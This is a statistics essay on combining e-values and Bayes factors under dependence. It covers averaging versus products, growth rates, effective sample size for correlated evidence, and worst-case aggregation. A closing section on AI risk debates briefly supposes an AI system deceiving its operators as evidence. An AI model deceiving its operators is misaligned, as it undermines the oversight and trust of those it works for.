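The worst case with a decreasing density is an e-value that is 0 with probability 0.9 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 20. Its mean is 1, and it exceeds 10 exactly 5% of the time. The log-normal e-value e^(*sZ* − *s*²/2) reaches *t* when *Z* is at least ln(*t*)/*s* + *s*/2. This cutoff is smallest when *s* = √(2 ln *t*), where it equals √(2 ln *t*). Setting it to 1.645, which a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time, gives *t* = 3.87. The third row requires the distribution of log *E* to be both symmetric and single-peaked, because either property alone leaves the threshold at 20.

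These gains depend on the shape being right. Blier-Wong and Wang inferred the shape for one test from a histogram of 10,000 simulated e-values, which is good evidence but not a proof. At the 10% level, their lower threshold of 5 rejected true nulls 3.0% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the standard threshold of 10, so even the lower threshold was conservative.

Knowing the shape of the merged value's distribution does not make an invalid merge valid. The product of five log-normal e-values with *s* = 1 and correlation 0.3 is log-normal, but its expectation is 20 instead of 1, and under a true null it exceeds 3.87 about 12% of the time. If the factors are instead independent and one of them has a density that decreases from 0 onward, the product does too, and the threshold of 10 applies.

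Blier-Wong and Wang also show that the largest likelihood ratio, which earlier failed as an e-value, can still be used for testing in some cases. Suppose every alternative shifts a normal mean upward, so that all the likelihood ratios rise with the sum of the observations. Under the null, each ratio reaches 20 only when the sum passes some cutoff, which happens with probability at most 5%. The largest ratio reaches 20 when the sum passes the lowest of these cutoffs, so this also happens with probability at most 5%. The analyst may therefore test with the best-fitting alternative, although its ratio has infinite expectation. The guarantee requires a sample size fixed in advance, and it generally fails when the alternatives point in different directions.

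In the table below, every assumption concerns the null only, and the tests are at the 5% level.

| Rule | Assumption | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | None | Σ *w*ₖ*E*ₖ | E-value |
| Grouped rule | Groups independent of one another | Product over groups of Σ *w*ₖ*E*ₖ | E-value |
| Average of *m*-fold products | Every *m* e-values independent, or all sequential | *U*ₘ | E-value |
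| Partial bets | Independent or sequential | ∏(1 − λ + λ*E*ₖ), λ fixed or set from earlier e-values | E-value |
| Product or partial bets | Negative dependence | ∏(1 − λ + λ*E*ₖ), λ constant | E-value |
| Discounted product | Expectation of the product at most *B* | (∏ *E*ₖ)/*B* | E-value |
| Tuned partial bets | Independent or simultaneous | Largest ∏(1 − λ + λ*E*ₖ) over λ ≥ 20 | Test |
| Largest average of products | Independent or simultaneous | Largest *U*ₙ ≥ 20 | Test |
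| Running average | Exchangeable, or shuffled once | (*E*₁ + … + *E*ₜ)/*t* ≥ 20 for some *t* | Test |
| Lower threshold | Known shape of the distribution | *E* ≥ 10, 7.49 or 3.87 | Test |

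## How much evidence does averaging give up?

If *K* pieces of evidence each have the factor *b*, their product has *K* log₂ *b* bits and their average has log₂ *b* bits, so averaging gives up (*K* − 1) log₂ *b* bits. For example, six factors of 4 multiply to 4,096, or 12 bits, and average to 4, or 2 bits, so averaging gives up 10 bits.

When the factors differ, the strongest one, *m*, sets the limits found earlier:

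$$\frac{m}{K} \;\le\; \text{average} \;\le\; m.$$

The average is therefore at most log₂ *K* bits below the strongest item, which is 3.3 bits for ten items. How much averaging loses relative to the product depends on how the evidence is spread. One factor of 1,024 and nine factors of 1 have a product of 1,024 and an average of 103, so averaging loses 3.3 of the 10 bits. Ten factors of 2 have the same product but an average of only 2, so averaging loses 9 of the 10 bits. If enough factors are below 1, the average can exceed the product. For example, a factor of 10 and four factors of 0.5 have a product of 0.625 and an average of 2.4.

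### Six factors under every rule

Suppose an analyst has six e-values against the same null hypothesis: 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10. Her combined e-value will be very different depending on whether she uses the rule for independent, partly dependent or arbitrarily dependent evidence.

| Rule | What she must know about the null | Result | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | All six independent | 9,600 | 13.2 |
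| Partial bets, half staked each time | All six independent | 557 | 9.1 |
| Average of threefold products | Every three independent | 128 | 7.0 |
| Discounted product | Log-normal with *s* = 1, equal correlation of at most 0.3 | 107 | 6.7 |
| Average of pairwise products | Every two independent | 26.9 | 4.7 |
| Grouped rule, {2, 3, 4} and {5, 8, 10} | The two groups independent | 23 | 4.5 |
| Average | Nothing | 5.33 | 2.4 |

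For the pairwise rule, she adds the products of all 15 pairs to get 403, then divides by 15. For the grouped rule, she multiplies the group averages, 3 and 7.67. For the discounted product, she divides the full product of 9,600 by 90, the largest expectation it can have under the null, given the stated assumption.

With the grouped rule, the number of groups matters more than which values are in each. Any split into two groups of three gives a combined value between 23 and 28.4, and any split into three pairs gives one between 101 and 149. An analyst who can justify treating the evidence as three independent groups instead of two gains about two bits.

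The top and bottom rows of the table differ by 10.8 bits. Whether averaging loses that much evidence depends on how much the six items contained, and we can't determine that from the six numbers alone.

### Growth rate

To compare rules before any data arrive, statisticians use the growth rate, the expected logarithm of the e-value under the alternative. Ramdas and Wang call it e-power, and the gambler in Kelly's 1956 paper maximizes the same quantity. Statisticians take the logarithm because e-values from successive experiments multiply, so their logarithms add. By the law of large numbers, the average logarithm per experiment converges to the growth rate. The probability that the running product exceeds any given threshold therefore approaches 1 if the growth rate is positive and 0 if it is negative.

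The plain expectation is a poor guide. In an example from Ramdas and Wang, each e-value is 4 or 0 with equal probability under the alternative. The product of ten has an expectation of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but it is 0 in all but one case in 1,024. A bettor who stakes a third of her fortune each time either doubles it or keeps two thirds of it. She gains 1 bit or loses 0.58, so she gains about 0.21 bits per bet on average, and after 100 bets she can expect about 21 bits. (The book prints a rate of log(4/3) per bet, which is actually the gain over two bets.)

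By the law of large numbers, the average of many such e-values settles near 2, the mean of a single e-value under the alternative. Averaging even a thousand of them therefore yields only about 1 bit of evidence.

The growth rate also gives a benchmark for how much evidence a data set contains. If the null and the alternative are both simple, no e-value has a higher growth rate than the likelihood ratio q/p of all the data together. To see why, recall that an e-value that averages exactly 1 under the null is itself a likelihood ratio u/p for some distribution *U*. Its growth rate falls short of the benchmark by

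$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\log (q/p)\big] - \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\log (u/p)\big] = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\log (q/u)\big].$$

The right side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *Q* and *U*, which is never negative. The benchmark is the divergence between the alternative and the null. For one normal reading with variance 1, whose mean is 0 under the null and *s* under the alternative, this benchmark is *s*²/2 in natural logarithms, or 0.72*s*² bits.

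Betting on the wrong alternative lowers the growth rate. If the true mean is *s* and the analyst bets on *t*, the rate is *ts* − *t*²/2, which is zero when *t* is twice *s* and negative when *t* is larger.

### How many independent items is a correlated stack worth?

In this example, the *K* readings *Z*ₖ are normal with variance 1. Each has mean 0 under the null and mean *s* under the alternative. Every pair has the same correlation *r* under both hypotheses. The separate e-values are then the log-normal ones from the earlier examples, *E*ₖ = e^(*sZ*ₖ − *s*²/2).

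An analyst who knows *r* can compute the joint likelihood ratio. Since the correlations are the same under both hypotheses, its logarithm is a linear function of the readings. The model treats all the readings alike, so only their sum *S* matters. The sum has variance *KD*, where

$$D = 1 + (K-1)r,$$

and its mean is 0 under the null and *Ks* under the alternative. For two normal distributions with means 0 and μ and a common variance *v*, the likelihood ratio is exp(μ*S*/*v* − μ²/(2*v*)). Putting in μ = *Ks* and *v* = *KD* gives

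$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{sS - Ks^2/2}{D}\Big) = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} E_k\Big)^{1/D}.$$

The correct joint factor is thus the product with its bits divided by *D*. Under the alternative, the expected value of *S* is *Ks*, so the growth rate is *Ks*²/(2*D*). A single reading has a growth rate of *s*²/2. The whole stack is therefore worth

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)r}$$

independent readings. As *K* grows, this number approaches 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.1, a million readings carry less evidence than ten independent ones.

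The growth rate of the plain average has no such simple formula, but three inequalities bound it. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so averaging is worth at least one reading. The expected logarithm is at most the logarithm of the expectation, and each *E*ₖ has expectation e^(*s*²) under the alternative, so the growth rate is at most *s*², which is worth two readings. The average is also a valid e-value, so its growth rate can't exceed the benchmark of *K*_eff readings.

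So in this model, averaging gives between one and two readings' worth of evidence, however many readings there are. When *s* is small, the figure is about 2 − 1/*K*_eff, by a second-order expansion of the logarithm. As *s* grows, it falls towards 1.

| Correlation *r* | Worth of ten readings | Worth of their average, small *s* | Limit for many readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.9 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 10 |
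| 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The expected logarithm of the product is *Ks*²/2 at every correlation, as if all ten readings were independent. This overstates the evidence, measured in bits, by a factor of 1.9 at *r* = 0.1 and 5.5 at *r* = 0.5.

Suppose each of the ten readings is expected to yield 3 bits, so that their product is expected to yield 30 bits whether or not they are independent. If they are independent, they do carry 30 bits, and the average yields between 3 and 6, so averaging loses most of the evidence. If their correlation is 0.5, they carry only 5.5 bits, and averaging loses at most 2.5.

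Under the same model, the six factors, whose product is 9,600, have a joint factor of about 450 if *r* is 0.1, 39 if it is 0.3, and 14 if it is 0.5. If *r* is 0.9, the joint factor is 5.3, almost exactly the average. The product exceeds the average by 10.8 bits. If *r* is 0.3, 7.9 of those bits come from treating dependent factors as independent, and averaging loses the other 2.9.

At that correlation, the discounted product for *s* = 1 is 107 and the joint factor is 39, and both are valid. The joint factor has the highest growth rate under the alternative, about +1.7 bits. The discounted product is also a likelihood ratio, but for an alternative in which every reading shifts by *sD* = 2.5 instead of 1. Because 2.5 is more than twice the true shift, the discounted product's growth rate is negative, about −2.2 bits. It is larger than the joint factor on this stack only because the six factors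 are unusually large. Their geometric mean is 4.6, whereas a typical factor under the alternative with *s* = 1 is 1.65.

Unlike averaging, the joint factor requires an estimate of the correlation, and the result is invalid if that estimate is too low. Suppose an analyst has ten readings with *s* = 1 and divides the bits by 1.9 because she believes that *r* is 0.1. If *r* is really 0.3, the expected value of her result under the null is about 12. If she overestimates *r*, her result stays valid but grows more slowly.

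All of this assumes that the alternative shifts every reading equally. If it doesn't, correlation can add evidence. Suppose two readings have correlation 0.5 and the alternative shifts only the first. The second is useless by itself, since its likelihood ratio is always 1. But it partly measures the noise that the two share, and a joint analysis can subtract that noise. Together the readings carry 1/(1 − 0.5²), or 1.33, times the evidence of the first alone. No merging rule can recover the extra third from the separate e-values, because the second e-value is 1 whatever the second reading is.

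### Simulations

Vovk and Wang tested averaging in the setting where it should do worst. As in their comparison with Fisher's method, they tested normal observations with mean −0.1 against mean 0, but they averaged 1,000 likelihood ratios instead of multiplying them. Averaging had "very little power". Across 1,000 random seeds, the median result never came near √10 (about 3.2), where evidence starts to count as substantial on Jeffreys's scale. Bonferroni's and Simes's rules, applied to p-values from the same data, also stayed far from significance.

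The two-reading limit explains the result for averaging. With a shift of 0.1, the average isn't expected to exceed e^0.01, or about 1.01, however many observations there are. The median of the product after 1,000 observations is e⁵, about 148, or 7.2 bits. Because the observations are independent and each provides almost no evidence alone, almost all of the loss from averaging is real.

The product, too, can perform poorly when the null holds for some of the evidence. In another experiment, Vovk and Wang drew 10,000 observations, the first half with mean −0.1 and the second half with mean 0. The product of the ordinary likelihood ratios rose steeply over the first half, then fell back to near 1, even though the null was false for half the data. The growth-rate formula predicts a gain of about 36 bits followed by an equal loss. Betting only half the fortune on each observation did far better,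 and the formula predicts about 18 bits by the end. In the simulation, this strategy finished about level with the reciprocal of Fisher's p-value.

Averaging did well when the evidence for a claim came from one item. In this setting, Vovk and Wang tested 20 separate null hypotheses with one observation each. Ten were false, with a mean of −4, and ten were true. To guard against false discoveries, their procedure replaces each e-value with the lowest average it can form with any set of the others. A second version uses the lowest product.

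A typical false null has an e-value of around 1,490, and the ten true nulls have e-values of about 0.5 each, because the bettor holds back half of each stake. The lowest average is then about (1,490 + 5)/11, or 136, which agrees with the simulated values of around 100. The lowest product is 1,490 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 1.5. With 200 hypotheses, half of them false, averaging still gave values around 10. Vovk and Wang left the product out of that plot because its results were so poor that they would have made the other curves hard to tell apart. Averaging came close to an optimistic upper bound on the e-values that Bonferroni's or Simes's p-values could support.

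This problem differed from merging evidence about one hypothesis, but the loss has the same source. Averaging one strong item with ten empty ones loses log₂ 11, or 3.5 bits, out of 10.5.

In their paper on sequential e-values, Vovk and Wang estimated growth rates by averaging the logarithm of the merged e-value over 1,000 runs of the example with 500 observations and a true mean of 0.3. Every variant multiplies the likelihood ratios, so the comparison measures only the evidence lost by betting on the wrong alternative. A bettor who knows the true mean can expect 32 bits. Always betting on 0.1 loses about 14 of them, and drawing the alternative at random between 0 and 0.5 before each observation loses about 8. If the informed bettor averaged her 500 likelihood ratios instead of multiplying them, she would end with about 1.09, or 0.13 bits. With independent data, even a bad choice of alternative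 loses much less evidence than averaging does.

Allowing for dependence also loses evidence when combining p-values, but less of it. The multiplier that turns Simes's rule into Hommel's grows like the logarithm of *K*, and for 1,000 p-values it is about 7.5, or 2.9 bits. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) finds a correction of this order for three methods, including Simes's, and a moderate loss of power. The loss is small partly because Simes's rule does little to accumulate weak evidence even when the p-values are independent, as its poor performance on the 1,000 observations suggests.

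Simulations of overlapping tests fit the formula for *K*_eff. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012), an earlier paper by Vovk and Wang, compares several ways of averaging p-values, from Bonferroni's rule at one extreme to the largest p-value at the other. It measures how often each method rejects, at the 5% level, the null that a sample has mean zero. The arithmetic and quadratic means performed well when the tests shared much of their data and were strongly correlated.

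## Does a Bayesian have a reason to average Bayes factors?

A Bayesian who knows how her pieces of evidence are related doesn't need a merging rule. She can compute the joint Bayes factor by the chain rule, and if the null is simple, that factor is an e-value. A reader who has only the separate Bayes factors can't do this. Averaging them gives her a guarantee about her odds, but the average usually differs from the joint Bayes factor.

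### What validity means for posterior odds

Let *O* be the prior odds on the alternative and *E* a valid merged e-value. The reader fixes *O* before she sees the data, so for every distribution *P* in the null

$$\mathbb{E}_P[O\times E] = O\;\mathbb{E}_P[E] \le O.$$

If the null is true, evidence merged this way does not, on average, raise her odds or her probability for the alternative. Her expected posterior odds are at most her prior odds. Because the probability *o*/(1 + *o*) is a concave function of the odds *o*, her expected posterior probability is at most the probability at her expected odds, which is at most her prior probability.

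Markov's inequality also bounds the chance of being misled in a single case. Raising the probability of the alternative from 1% to 50% takes a factor of 99, and if the null is true, a valid merge produces a factor that large with probability at most 1/99. An invalid merge has no such guarantee. In the earlier example, the product of ten log-normal e-values with correlation 0.3 turns a 1% prior into expected odds of about 7,400 to 1 for a false alternative.

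For the six factors 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10, the choice of rule matters far more than most disagreements about the prior:

| Rule | Factor | Posterior from a 1% prior | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 9,600 | 99% | 99.9% |
| Grouped rule | 23 | 19% | 72% |
| Average | 5.33 | 5% | 37% |

The guarantee concerns only what happens when the null is true. The constant 1 satisfies it too, and a reader who used it as her Bayes factor would never change her mind. A Bayesian also wants calibrated probabilities, so that about 9% of the claims she gives a 9% probability turn out to be true, and the guarantee doesn't ensure this.

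### The joint factor can be almost anything

Suppose two signs, A and B, each appear with probability 0.5 under the alternative and 0.05 under the null, so each sign that appears has a Bayes factor of 10. If both appear, the average of the two factors is 10 and their product is 100. But the correct factor is the probability that both appear under the alternative divided by the probability that both appear under the null, and neither of these can be calculated from the separate probabilities.

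They do limit them. Two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The probability that at least one happens is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), and this can't exceed 1. Together these facts give the Fréchet bounds:

$$\max\big(0,\;P(A)+P(B)-1\big)\;\le\;P(A\text{ and }B)\;\le\;\min\big(P(A),\,P(B)\big).$$

Every value in between is possible. Here the probability of both signs lies between 0 and 0.5 under the alternative and between 0 and 0.05 under the null, and the bounds allow any combination of the two probabilities.

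| Both signs under the alternative | Both signs under the null | Joint factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (full overlap) | 0.05 (full overlap) | 10 |
| 0.25 (independent) | 0.0025 (independent) | 100 |
| 0.5 (full overlap) | 0.0025 (independent) | 200 |
| 0.25 (independent) | 0.05 (full overlap) | 5 |
| 0.01 (they rarely coincide) | 0.05 (full overlap) | 0.2 |

As the null probability shrinks towards 0, the joint Bayes factor grows without limit. It can therefore take any value from 0 upward, so the average is neither an upper nor a lower bound on it.

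In the last row, the average of 10 overstates the evidence by a factor of fifty, even though it is a valid e-value. Validity applies across all the data that might have turned up, so the average can overstate the evidence for some outcomes and understate it for others. In that row, exactly one sign appears 98% of the time under the alternative and never under the null, so seeing exactly one sign rules out the null, yet the average is then only about 5.3.

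In the more ordinary rows, averaging can give poorly calibrated probabilities. Among 10,000 cases with a 1% prior, the alternative is true in 100. If the signs are independent, both appear in 25 of those 100 cases and in about 25 of the other 9,900. A reader who averages gives each of these cases a 9% probability, but the alternative is true in about half of them. If the signs overlap fully, both appear in 50 of the 100 and 495 of the 9,900, so 9% is right.

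The bounds are more useful when the signs are common. If each sign appears with probability 0.9 under the alternative and 0.6 under the null, both appear together with probability between 0.8 and 0.9 under the alternative and between 0.2 and 0.6 under the null. The joint factor is then between 1.33 and 4.5, compared with 1.5 for each sign alone. Large factors usually come from signs that are rare under the null, and for those signs the bounds barely constrain the joint factor.

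### The answer depends on which hypothesis is the null

A Bayes factor of 5 for one hypothesis is a factor of 1/5 for its rival. Averaging doesn't preserve this reciprocal relation. Bayes factors of 10, 5 and 0.2 against the null average 5.07. Their reciprocals, 0.1, 0.2 and 5, average 1.77 against the alternative. Both averages exceed 1, so the same three items of evidence seem to count against both hypotheses.

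From a 1% prior, the reader who averages the Bayes factors reaches a posterior probability of 4.9% for the alternative. If she instead treats the alternative as the hypothesis under test, she averages the reciprocals of the factors and gets 1.77. She then multiplies the 99 to 1 odds against the alternative by 1.77, which gives it a posterior probability of 0.57%. The two methods agree only when all the factors are equal, because otherwise the average of several positive numbers times the average of their reciprocals is greater than 1.

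The two numbers are compatible as betting results, because one Skeptic bets against the null and another against the alternative, and both can make money on the same data. A single reader updating her odds has a harder time using them, since she has to decide which mistake she wants protection from before she can merge the evidence.

The geometric mean avoids the problem. It is 2.15 for these factors and 0.46, which is 1/2.15, for their reciprocals. It is valid in both directions if both hypotheses are simple, but it never exceeds the average, so using it gives up still more evidence.

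Averaging also barely responds to counterevidence. If the 0.2 were 0, meaning that the alternative rules out the observation, the product would be 0 and the alternative would be refuted, but the average would still be 5. This seems to me the most damaging objection, at least if the alternative is a single hypothesis that every item of evidence bears on.

### The alternative for which the average is exact

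There is a reply, and it turns on what the alternative is. Suppose that under the alternative only one item carries the signal. Nature picks item *k* with probability *w*ₖ and draws its data from *q*ₖ instead of the null distribution *p*ₖ. All the other items then behave as they would under the null, given what item *k* turned out to be. If *p*(*x*) is the joint probability of all the data under a simple null, this alternative gives the data the probability

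$$m(x)=\sum_k w_k\;q_k(x_k)\;p(\text{other items}\mid x_k)=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{q_k(x_k)}{p_k(x_k)}\;p(x).$$

The second step uses only the fact that *p*(*x*) equals *p*ₖ(*x*ₖ) times the conditional probability of the other items. Dividing by *p*(*x*) leaves

$$\frac{m(x)}{p(x)}=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{q_k(x_k)}{p_k(x_k)},$$

which is the weighted average of the separate factors. The dependence between the items has cancelled, whatever it was.

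A constant weight *w*₀ can also represent the probability that no item carries the signal. So if the inputs are Bayes factors, every admissible rule in Wang's theorem gives a Bayes factor against a simple null.

The phrase "given what item *k* turned out to be" matters when the items are dependent. If the items are copies of one report, the others repeat whatever item *k* shows. If they are normally distributed readings with correlation *r*, shifting the mean of item *k* by *s* shifts the means of the others by *rs*.

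If the items are independent under both hypotheses, the average of the reciprocals, 1.77, is also a Bayes factor. It measures the evidence for a hypothesis in which one randomly chosen item behaves as under the null and the other two carry the signal, relative to the full alternative, in which all three carry it. The 5.07 and the 1.77 don't contradict each other, because they compare different pairs of hypotheses.

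This reply depends on how the individual Bayes factors were computed. In the example with signs A and B, suppose the signs are independent under the null and either is equally likely to be the carrier. Sign A then appears with probability ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.275 under the alternative, so its own Bayes factor is 5.5, not 10. A reader who believes in a single carrier can use the 10 only as the factor A would have if A were the carrier. If an analyst computed the 10 from how often A appears when the alternative is true, the average applies to a different alternative. The two interpretations of the 10 agree when the signs overlap fully.

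### When is that alternative believable?

Radar and sonar operators often face this kind of problem. *On One Problem in Multichannel Signal Detection* (2017) treats a system with many channels, at most one of which contains a signal. Given prior probabilities for the channels, the test that misses the fewest signals at a fixed false-alarm rate multiplies each channel's likelihood ratio by its prior probability, adds up the results, and compares the sum with a threshold. Engineers also use a maximum a posteriori test, which uses only the channel most likely to contain the signal given the data.

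Averaging likelihood ratios can do better than taking their maximum even when the signal is in only one place. Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, compared the two methods for a signal of unknown position and length in a noisy series. The maximum was optimal only for the shortest signals, and the average was only slightly worse there. For all longer signals, the average was optimal. The likelihood ratios come from overlapping stretches of one series, so a single signal raises many of them, and so raises the average.

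Another example comes from genetics, where a genome-wide study may examine around 600,000 variants, and an association with any one of them would make the null of "no association" false. Wilson (2019), in *The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests*, used this kind of Bayesian model averaging to motivate a rule for combining p-values. *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests* obtains the mean Bayes factor by taking the alternative to be a mixture of the individual alternatives. In one of its models, a p-value *p* has the Bayes factor ξ*p*^(ξ−1), where ξ lies between 0 and 1. For small ξ this is close to ξ/*p*, so the mean Bayes factor is close to ξ divided by the harmonic mean of the p-values.

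Averaging is a poor fit for repeated trials of one drug. If the drug works, it should work in most of the trials, but averaging corresponds to an alternative in which it works in one of six trials and does nothing in the others. The average suits rival mechanisms when only one can be real and each would produce its own evidence. It also suits reports that largely repeat one another.

A reader can check whether averaging fits her beliefs by asking which items would carry the signal. If the alternative is true and the weights are equal, the probability that a given item is the carrier is its Bayes factor divided by the sum of the factors. The six factors sum to 32, so this probability is 31% for the item with factor 10 and 6% for the item with factor 2. If she thinks several of the six would be genuine at once, she doesn't believe the alternative under which the average factor, 5.33, is correct.

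Other merging rules match other beliefs about how many items carry the signal, as long as the items are independent under the null. If exactly two randomly chosen items carry it, independently of each other, the Bayes factor is the average of the pairwise products. If each item carries it independently with probability λ, the Bayes factor is the final wealth of a bettor who starts with 1 and stakes a fraction λ of current wealth on each item in turn.

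Even a small weight on all six being carriers can greatly change the Bayes factor. Suppose the reader gives 99% of her weight to a single carrier and 1% to all six. Her Bayes factor is 0.99 × 5.33 + 0.01 × 9,600, or about 101, which raises a 1% prior probability for the hypothesis to 51%. The average, 5.33, describes her view only if she is very sure there is a single carrier.

### Modelling the dependence, or putting a prior on it

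A textbook Bayesian would model how the items are related. In the earlier model of equally correlated normal readings, the joint Bayes factor for the six items raises a 1% prior to 82% at a correlation of 0.1, 28% at 0.3, 12% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.9, and only the result at 0.9 agrees with the one from averaging.

Election forecasters have to choose how much correlation to assume between polling errors in different states. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Nate Silver of FiveThirtyEight wrote that his model would give Hillary Clinton a 99.8% chance of winning if those errors were independent. Levy and Razin quote him in *Combining Forecasts in the Presence of Ambiguity over Correlation Structures*, and note that FiveThirtyEight assumed more correlation than most forecasters and was among the most cautious about her chances.

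If the reader can't settle on one model, she can spread a prior over several. She must then average the probabilities under each hypothesis before dividing, as in the burglar-alarm example. Suppose all the signs are like A and B, and she gives 1% to the possibility that they overlap fully and 99% to independence, under both hypotheses. If all *K* signs appear, her joint factor is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.5+0.99\times0.5^K}{0.01\times0.05+0.99\times0.05^K}.$$

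| Signs observed | Product | Factor with a 1% chance of full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 85 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 206 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 132 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 41 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 12 |

As more signs agree, the factor climbs to about 200 and then falls back towards 10, the average of the individual factors. Under the null, six independent signs appear together less than once in 60 million cases, whereas overlapping signs do so once in 20. Even a 1% suspicion of overlap therefore accounts for nearly all the null probability of six agreeing signs, and further agreement mostly convinces the Bayesian that the signs have a common source. In this example, an ordinary prior is enough to lead her to the average in the limit.

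The result depends on complete overlap being possible, because with partial overlap each new sign would still add something. The prior on dependence is also hard to justify. In *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Combining Forecasts*, Levy and Razin (2021) question models that assume people have a prior over all the information structures behind the forecasts they see. They propose keeping only the explanations that make the observed forecasts most likely and basing the prediction on one of those. If we applied this to signs A and B with their frequencies held fixed, we would select full overlap under both hypotheses, because that makes seeing both signs most probable, and the Bayes factor would be 10.

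### Taking the worst case

A reader who will not commit to any prior on the dependence can choose the strategy with the best worst-case payoff across all possible forms of dependence. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) solve this problem in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* for someone who understands each source separately but knows nothing about how the sources are related. With two possible states of the world and two actions, the solution is to use the best single source and ignore the rest.

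In their example, a treatment gains 30 for a Covid patient and loses 20 for a flu patient, and the two diseases are equally likely. A cough appears in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, and a fever appears in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. Treating everyone who coughs yields an average of ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient, however the symptoms are related. Treating everyone without a fever yields 6.5. No strategy that uses both symptoms guarantees more than 8.5.

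If the symptoms were independent within each disease, the best strategy would be to treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough, which would yield 8.75. Under the least favourable dependence, the same strategy yields 7.5. Assuming independence therefore gains 0.25 if the assumption is right and can lose 1 if it is wrong.

The proof is short for two states and two actions. A strategy's expected payoff depends only on two probabilities, that of treating a Covid patient and that of treating a flu patient. The doctor can attain some pairs of probabilities by using one symptom alone, and any mixture of these pairs by randomizing between strategies. De Oliveira and colleagues show that for some dependence between the symptoms, the doctor can attain no other pairs by using both. Since the expected payoff is linear in the two probabilities, no mixture does better than the best pair attainable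 from one symptom.

As a merging rule, this is a weighted average with all the weight on one item, chosen for its expected payoff before the factors are seen. de Oliveira and colleagues also cite a result by Arieli and others that, when the sources are symmetric, following one picked at random is optimal in the worst case. The expected factor of a randomly picked item is the equal-weight average. Worst-case reasoning therefore leads to rules close to averaging, but not for the reason that makes averaging valid. The payoff guarantee covers both states, whereas validity covers only the null.

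One source is guaranteed to be enough only when there are two states and two actions. If the doctor also has a flu treatment with the payoffs reversed, and may give either treatment, both or neither, then using one symptom for both decisions guarantees 15, while using cough for the Covid treatment and fever for the flu treatment guarantees 17. In general, with two states and *n* actions, at most *n* − 1 sources are needed, however many are available, and each is used for the comparison where it works best. With three or more states, even a choice between two actions may require several sources.

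Weak evidence does not accumulate under this criterion. With two states, some worst-case optimal strategy never goes beyond the most extreme action that a single source justifies. Suppose a reader would act at a probability of 20%, starts at 1% and sees signs A and B. Either sign alone takes her to 9%, which is too low to act. If she knew the signs were independent, she would reach 50% and act. The worst-case strategy is to do nothing, because that is the best action given either sign alone.

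Knowing that the sources are related only through a common origin, such as a shared dataset, does not narrow the possible joint distributions, because any of them can arise that way. If the reader knows the joint distribution within each of several groups, she can treat each group as one source and apply the same results. The grouped rule is for the opposite case, where the relations within groups are unknown and the groups are independent.

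De Oliveira and colleagues let the dependence be unfavourable before anyone sees the data, which suits a guideline for many patients. Levy and Razin consider someone who already has the forecasts in hand. For her, unlimited dependence would be fatal. The joint factor for signs A and B can be as low as 0, so the worst case would wipe out any evidence. They therefore limit the dependence by a number *a*: under each hypothesis, the joint probability of the signals must lie between 1/*a* and *a* times the product of their separate probabilities. The numerator and the denominator of the joint factor can each be off by a factor of *a*, so

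$$\frac{\text{product}}{a^2}\;\le\;\text{joint factor}\;\le\;a^2\times\text{product}.$$

Levy and Razin prove that every posterior in the corresponding range is possible. For the six factors, *a* = 2 gives a joint factor between 2,400 and 38,400, which raises a 1% prior to at least 96%. With *a* = 10, the lower end is 96, which raises the same prior to 49%. The lower end falls to the factors' average, 5.33, only when *a* is about 42.

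Someone who acts on the lowest probability in the range is cautious with few forecasts and bold with many. Suppose investors with even prior odds each put the chance of a boom at 60%, and one of them has *a* = 3. Six such forecasts, including her own, give odds of 1.5⁶/9, or 1.27, at the lower end, so she invests less than she would on her own forecast alone. Seven give 1.9, so she invests more. As forecasts accumulate, their product outweighs the effect of any fixed *a*. Levy and Razin use this to explain why raters of complex mortgage securities could consider many correlation scenarios and still behave as if defaults were independent.

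They say that the same holds for someone with a prior over the dependence. This seems to contradict the table, where a 1% chance of full overlap kept the factor near 10. The results differ because the claim relies on a bound: the null probability of seeing all the signs is at most *a* times the product of their separate probabilities. For *K* fully overlapping signs, it is 20^(*K*−1) times the product, so two signs require *a* = 20 and six require 3.2 million. Holding *a* fixed as *K* grows therefore assumes that the evidence isn't copied, and the argument that many forecasts outweigh the doubt applies only to a reader who can rule copying out.

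## Are the likelihood ratios quoted in AI risk debates e-values?

People who argue about AI risk often state their evidence as a likelihood ratio. For example, someone reads that an AI system deceived its operators and says such an incident is three times as likely if an AI catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The 3 is her Bayes factor, so she can multiply her own odds by it. It is usually not an e-value, so the guarantee behind averaging e-values doesn't cover it.

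A likelihood ratio quoted in an AI risk debate is an e-value against the null hypothesis "no catastrophe" only if it meets several conditions. The person quoting it must have fixed it, as a function of what might happen, before seeing the evidence. That function must average at most 1 in every world without a catastrophe. Nobody may have chosen which ratios to report after looking at the results.

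### Fixing the factor in advance

Suppose a forecaster thinks a certain kind of AI incident has a 30% chance of occurring in a given year if a catastrophe is coming, and a 10% chance otherwise. A year with an incident then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and a year without one gives 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Under the null hypothesis that no catastrophe is coming, the expected likelihood ratio is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1, so the likelihood ratio is an e-variable, provided the 10% is right.

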